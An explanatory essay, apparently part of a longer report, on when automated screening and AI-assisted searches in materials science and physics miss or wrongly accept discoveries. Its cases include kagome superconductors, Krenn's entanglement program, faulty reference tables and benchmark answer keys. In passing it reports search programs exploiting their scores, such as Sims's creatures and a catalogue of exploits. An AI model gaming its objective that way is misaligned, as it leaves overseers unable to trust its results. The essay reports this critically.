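Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Theory of Superconductivity in LaRu3Si2 and Predictions of New Kagome Flat Band*, started from LaRu3Si2, which superconducts below about 7 kelvin (K). Its ruthenium atoms form a kagome lattice, a pattern of triangles that meet at their corners. They tried all combinations of elements up to bismuth in the same structure. For each non-magnetic metal close enough to the hull, they calculated how strongly electrons interact with the vibrations of the atoms, which determines the transition temperature of ordinary superconductors.

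| Stage | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Possible formulas, with 83 elements on three kinds of site | about 550,000 |
| Non-magnetic metals within 0.1 eV per atom of the hull | 3,063 |
| Predicted to superconduct above 1 K | 428 |
| Predicted to superconduct above 5 K | 58 |

YRu₃B₂ was among the 58, with a predicted transition at 6.8 K. Albu Mustaf, Sajilesh and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Guided Discovery of Kagome Superconductors YRu3B2 and LuRu3B2*, made it by melting the elements together in an electric arc. They describe the earlier screening as accelerated by machine learning. Deng and colleagues describe only first-principles calculations in their method, so it is unclear what a trained model contributed.

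The measured superconducting transitions were at 0.81 K for YRu₃B₂ and 0.95 K for LuRu₃B₂. The electrical resistance fell to zero, the heat capacity jumped, and the samples expelled magnetic fields from nearly their whole volume. The heat capacity and magnetic measurements matter because a thin thread of some other superconductor can carry current without resistance. The LuRu₃B₂ sample did contain a trace of pure ruthenium, but ruthenium superconducts only below about 0.5 K, and a trace could not expel the field from about 90% of the sample's volume.

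The prediction that YRu₃B₂ superconducts was therefore correct, but the predicted temperature was more than eight times too high. Part of the error came from the coarse grids that Deng and colleagues used to screen so many compounds. Albu Mustaf and colleagues recalculated both compounds on finer grids, but their paper gives two conflicting sets of results. The set consistent with their calculated interaction strengths is 1.88 K for YRu₃B₂ and 3.27 K for LuRu₃B₂, which is still 2 to 3.5 times too high.

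LuRu₃B₂ also shows that a sanity check can reject a real discovery. The original screening overlooked this superconductor because some of its calculated vibrations had imaginary frequencies, a sign that the atoms would lower their energy by leaving the assumed structure. This is normally a sensible reason to reject a crystal.

Two other groups made YRu₃B₂ independently and reported their results in the same month, December 2025. In Tokyo, Gaggl, Misawa and colleagues (2025, *Bulk superconductivity in the kagome metal YRu3B2*) measured a transition at 0.71 K. Winiarski, Walczak and colleagues (2025, *YRu3B2*), from Gdańsk and Princeton, found it at 0.63 K. The values may differ because the samples did, but three groups with their own samples are unlikely to have made the same mistake. The evidence for LuRu₃B₂ comes from one group.

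The replications leave little doubt about the property, but they are much weaker evidence for the screening method. Gaggl and colleagues point out that chemists had already made YRu₃B₂, in a study published in 1980, and found no superconductivity down to 1.2 K. That result was correct, and it contradicted the prediction of 6.8 K. According to Winiarski and colleagues, a version with thorium in place of half the yttrium was known to superconduct at about 1.4 to 1.5 K. Without any screening, a chemist who knew this might have expected pure YRu₃B₂ to superconduct at a lower temperature.

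To test the screening, researchers would need to measure samples of both the compounds it rejected and those it recommended. If compounds in the two samples superconduct equally often, the ranking does not help find superconductors. LuRu₃B₂, the only overlooked compound in this experiment, had the higher transition temperature of the two.

Two compounds, one of which the screening had missed, cannot establish the claim in Aalto University's *Researchers identify new superconductors unlocking process that could yield thousands more* that the work is a breakthrough that makes new superconductors much faster to find. A workflow from another project, described in Hire's *From Data to Discovery*, gives the claim some support. It reduced about 1.3 million candidates to 700 with a DFT-calculated transition above 5 K, and led to new superconductors made of hafnium, beryllium and niobium. Its screening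 had a precision of 87%, but that figure appears to measure agreement with DFT, in which case it does not predict success in the laboratory. YRu₃B₂ also passed a 5 K threshold in the calculations.

### What a report should state

Readers can do this kind of weighing only if a paper gives them the necessary facts. The most important are:

- **The number of candidates tried.** The best of a million needs stronger evidence than the best of ten. The total should include abandoned runs, and every percentage needs a clear denominator. Prakash and colleagues' mSUN of 45.5% is a share of all 2,500 crystals. As a share of only the valid ones, it would be 65.2%.
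- **The selection rule.** A paper should explain how the team chose which candidates to check, and whether it decided before seeing the results. It should also list every exclusion, as Prakash and colleagues did for their two failed DFT calculations.
- **The guards that failed.** An exploit in one project may appear in another that uses a similar score. Prakash and colleagues' catalogue of five exploits is a good model.
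- **The reference data behind each claim.** For stability, this means the number of competing phases. For novelty, it means the databases and literature searched, with dates.

For YRu₃B₂, most of this information is available but spread over several papers. Albu Mustaf and colleagues give the original and measured temperatures, and Gaggl and colleagues cite the earlier synthesis. None of these papers gives the number of other listed compounds that someone tried and failed to make or measure, which is needed to calculate how often the screening is right.

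## When is a result that looks like an error a real discovery?

Any test that rejects artefacts will also reject some real discoveries. A result that breaks a known limit or contradicts a reference table is usually wrong, but occasionally the error is in the limit or the table. The best-documented case in automated search comes from quantum optics.

### Ten dimensions instead of nine

In March 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn was using a program to design experiments that produce entangled photons. Measurements on entangled photons give matching results, although no photon has a definite result beforehand. The dimension of the entanglement is the number of possible matching results. In Krenn's colour analogy, if both photons in a pair can turn out red or both can turn out green, the entanglement has two dimensions, and adding blue makes three.

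Krenn told Dharna and colleagues that his program simulated how each piece of equipment in his laboratory changes light. It combined the pieces at random, calculated the resulting quantum state and reported any set-up that left all the photons maximally entangled. It also added useful set-ups to its list of parts so it could reuse them in later designs.

One part was a nonlinear crystal, which converts some of a laser's light into pairs of photons. Krenn allowed two crystals and two pairs. Each pair could have three matching results, so he expected at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions for the four photons together. A week later, the program had found a state with 10.

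Krenn thought the program's result should have been impossible. After a few days of discussion with his PhD adviser, Anton Zeilinger, he realized that his limit assumed each crystal would emit one pair of photons. In the program's design, either the first crystal emitted all four photons or the second did, and the final state was a superposition of these two cases. The design also aligned the photons' paths so that they seemed to have passed through both crystals. The nine combinations do not include these cases, so his limit did not apply to the design.

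Sims's falling creatures and the design from Krenn's program both succeeded by breaking an assumption that nobody had written down. The design produced the more complex entanglement that Krenn wanted, whereas the creatures fell when Sims wanted them to walk.

### From a suspected error to a principle

A simpler arrangement shows how the idea works. Place two crystals in a row so that photons from the first travel along the same paths as photons from the second. Each crystal emits only pairs in which both photons are red, and a device between the crystals turns the first crystal's photons green. If the laser is weak, usually at most one crystal emits a pair. If nothing except colour could reveal which crystal it was, the state of the pair is

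(|green, green⟩ + |red, red⟩) / √2

This is two-dimensional entanglement, although neither crystal produces any entanglement by itself. A third crystal and another colour change would add a third dimension, and so on. *Entanglement by Path Identity* (Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues, 2016) describes this method for any number of dimensions and extends it to larger groups of photons. Krenn says that he and his coauthors did not invent the idea and only analysed what the computer had shown them.

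The program had rediscovered a technique from a 1991 experiment by Leonard Mandel's group, which Krenn had not known about. *Quantum Indistinguishability by Path Identity* (2021), a review of the subject, describes an earlier proposal by the physicist Lucien Hardy to entangle two photons by overlapping the output of two crystals. Krenn's recollection that nobody had connected the technique with entanglement before is therefore slightly overstated. The extension to many dimensions and more photons was new.

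The explanation also led to new results. Krenn's team counted the ways to combine one, two, three and four photon-pair sources and got 1, 1, 6 and 6,240. An online encyclopedia of number sequences listed the same numbers for a problem in graph theory, the study of networks of points and lines. The problem asks how many ways all the lines in a fully connected network can be divided into sets that each pair up all the points. The six lines connecting four points A, B, C and D can be divided in only one way, into AB and CD, AC and BD, and AD and BC.

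Physicists can now translate a question about photons into one about networks, solve it, and translate the answer back. Several groups have confirmed some of the resulting predictions in the laboratory. *Experimental High-Dimensional Entanglement by Path Identity* (2019) reports an experiment on the original principle. The researchers matched the frequency and other properties of the photons from the two crystals, because any difference could have revealed which crystal a pair came from.

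### When the reference is wrong

Krenn's limit came from his own reasoning. In other cases, a model's prediction contradicts a published value, and people naturally blame the model. Sebastian Pios, a theoretical chemist at Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou, blamed an AI model when its predicted boiling points contradicted a reference database that chemists have used for about 75 years. According to Inc. Russia, he then checked the original literature and found that some of the database's values were wrong. Through the model, he also found a typing error in an old paper and faulty measurements from about a century ago that later reference works had copied.

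The news reports do not say how many times the model was wrong, so they do not show how often such a disagreement comes from an error in the reference. However, references often conflict. Chemical Processing's *Plant InSites* compares three major references and finds that their boiling points for more than half of 73 common chemicals differ by more than rounding would explain.

*Predicting Aqueous Solubility of Organic Molecules Using Deep Learning Models* (2021) traces some of a model's largest apparent errors to the data. For one molecule, the listed solubility belonged to a substance that forms when the molecule breaks down. For another, two published values differed by a factor of more than 1,000, and the model's prediction was closer to the one missing from the database.

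Sometimes two conflicting numbers are both right because they measure different things. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* (2026) gives the example of superconductors, which lose their resistance over a range of temperatures. Researchers may report the start, the middle or the end of that range as the transition temperature.

Wrong reference data can also make a search reject good candidates. Researchers in South Korea used AI agents to check nearly 130,000 recorded structures of metal–organic frameworks (porous crystals that can absorb gases) against the papers that first described them. More than a quarter of the records contained errors, most often missing or misplaced hydrogen atoms, according to Pravda.ru's *Научный мир годами верил пустышке*. Because of these errors, a simulated search for materials that capture carbon dioxide from air had overlooked 236 promising compounds and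 wrongly accepted others. The corrections seem reliable, since *LitMOF* (2025), the paper on the project, reports that 98.8% of 1,000 manually checked structures matched the original publications.

### Answers that experts had marked wrong

Physics tests for AI models have had the same problem. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished research problems from specialists, each with a numerical answer that is hard to guess. They first marked several answers from GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, as wrong. The specialists then found subtle errors in their own solutions, and after they corrected these, the model had 49 of the 50 right. Its score before the review was close to 90%, according to unwire.hk's *GPT-6 Astra 做未公開物理題 50 題答對 49 題兼挑出人手答案錯處* (2026). The physicist Andreas Karch said that one of the flawed solutions was his.

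Rechecking only the answers marked wrong can raise a score but never lower it, because it misses cases where the model's answer and the reference answer share the same error. These cases probably matter little here, since two independent errors would rarely produce the same number, but they could matter if both answers relied on the same faulty paper.

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), experts reviewed 308 apparent errors on six physics benchmarks. They attributed 194 to faulty questions or reference answers, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. One grading program gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6P/18, which is the same quantity.

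These proportions would not apply to a typical set of wrong answers. On four of the benchmarks, the experts reviewed only questions that a very strong model had failed on every attempt. If a model solves nearly all sound problems, most of its consistent failures will be on faulty ones. With a weaker model, more of the failures would be the model's own errors.

### What a score for flat bands leaves out

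An evaluator can also reject a good candidate because its definition of success is too narrow. Okabe, Kishida and colleagues studied this in a search for materials with flat bands (*Reward misalignment as an opportunity for materials discovery*, 2026). A band is a range of energies that electrons can have in a crystal, and it is flat if the energy hardly changes with the electron's momentum. When a flat band lies near the Fermi level (the energy up to which electrons fill the available states), interactions between electrons have stronger effects and can lead to magnetism or unusual superconductivity.

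The team scores each crystal using only bands that stay within 0.2 eV of the Fermi level over at least half of a standard path through the possible momenta. The score measures how much the energy varies there. A crystal with no such band gets the worst possible score.

Ten experts compared the same 200 pairs of band diagrams and chose the one they preferred in each. Leaving out ties, the majority agreed with the score on 83% of the pairs. To find out whether the remaining disagreements were random mistakes, Okabe and colleagues compared the experts with each other. If two experts depart from the score independently, at rates e₁ and e₂, they should disagree with each other at a rate of

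e₁(1 − e₂) + e₂(1 − e₁)

If both rates are 20%, for example, the two experts should disagree on 32% of the pairs. The experts disagreed less than the formula predicts in 44 of the 45 possible pairings, so they tended to depart from the score on the same diagrams.

This alone does not prove that they shared a criterion. If 40% of the comparisons were so close that everyone guessed, and everyone followed the score on the rest, each expert would still depart from the score 20% of the time, but two experts would disagree on only 20% of the pairs. Okabe and colleagues accounted for difficulty and concluded that it could not explain the whole gap. They also estimated that about 5% of the choices in their larger training set were mistakes, while 21% of the votes collected with it disagreed with the score.

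They then trained a model on the experts' choices. The model gave high ranks to some crystals whose bands are flat along only part of the path, including KCo₂As₂ and CoGa, two known compounds that the score would have discarded. In KCo₂As₂, a band that is flat in one direction produces a sharp peak in the number of available electron states. Other researchers had already used this band to explain why the compound responds more strongly to a magnetic field as it warms above 100 K.

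A band that is flat over part of the path does not guarantee many electron states at the Fermi level, and even a fully flat band does not establish magnetism or superconductivity. In KCo₂As₂, for example, the calculated peak lies 0.26 eV above the Fermi level. The experts may also share a habit of judgement that has little to do with which materials turn out to be interesting. The study gives good evidence that the score omits something experts look for, but so far only calculations support the team's new candidates.

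### What each mistake costs

A threshold should depend on the loss from each kind of mistake, testing a false candidate or missing a real one. Suppose a search produces 1,000 candidates, of which 10 are real, and a laboratory can choose between three thresholds. Testing one false candidate is a loss of 1. The last three columns give the total loss from mistakes if missing a real candidate is a loss of 10, 30 or 100.

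| Threshold | Real candidates missed | False candidates tested | Miss costs 10 | Miss costs 30 | Miss costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 1 | 100 | 110 | 130 | **200** |
| Medium | 2 | 40 | 60 | **100** | 240 |
| Strict | 4 | 10 | **50** | 130 | 410 |

The strict threshold is best if a missed discovery is a smaller loss than 15 tests, and the loose one is best if it is a larger loss than 60. A strict chemical filter that rejects many real compounds can therefore make sense for a laboratory with many similar candidates, but not for one looking for a single exceptional material.

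For a single surprising result, let p be the chance that it is real, F the cost of pursuing it if it is false, and M the cost of dismissing it if it is real. Pursuing it has an expected cost of (1 − p)F, and dismissing it has an expected cost of pM. Pursuing it is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

If a check takes four days and a missed discovery would waste 400 days of work, a result is worth checking if its chance of being real is above 1%. If a false announcement would waste 400 days and delaying a true one would waste 40, the result is worth announcing only if that chance is above 91%. A result with a 5% chance of being real is therefore worth checking but not yet worth announcing.

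Laboratories rarely test rejected candidates (LuRu₃B₂ was an exception), so it is hard to know how many real ones a threshold rejects. Testing a random sample of the rejects helps little when real candidates are rare. In the table, the strict threshold rejects 984 candidates, 4 of them real, so a random sample of 50 would contain no real ones about 81% of the time.

A better method is to include examples whose status is already known. *Known Good, Known Bad* (2026) describes a pilot test of AI judgement that used one verified chemistry experiment and five altered versions. One altered version gave the mass of the product as 4.80 grams instead of 2.20, which implies an impossible yield of 121%. The altered versions test for false acceptance and the verified one tests for false rejection, although one verified experiment is far too few to estimate the false rejection rate.

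*FrontierPhysics* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, applied its grading rules to reference papers and reports supplied by its task writers. Most did well, but one original paper scored only 50%, and some references failed a requirement marked essential. A low score from such rules is therefore weak evidence against an unusual result until someone has checked the rules. Checking them on known results can still understate how often they reject real discoveries, which may be less familiar and so more likely to fail.

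### Explaining the result and predicting another

A practical test for a surprising result is whether someone can explain its mechanism and use the explanation to predict something new. The prediction matters because people can also explain false results, as they did for LK-99. Krenn's explanation predicted that other arrangements of crystals would produce entanglement, and experiments confirmed it.

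The same test can expose an artefact. Refining the mesh exposes checkerboards, because a truly stiff design would keep nearly all its stiffness on a finer mesh.

A suspected reference error can lead to a very specific prediction. If a table is wrong, the original paper should contain a different number or a flawed measurement, and Pios found examples of both.

A real effect can also go unexplained for a long time. Physicists discovered superconductivity in 1911 and had no accepted theory of its mechanism until 1957, but they could repeat the measurements in the meantime. A missing explanation is therefore a reason to repeat the experiment under different conditions, not to discard the result.
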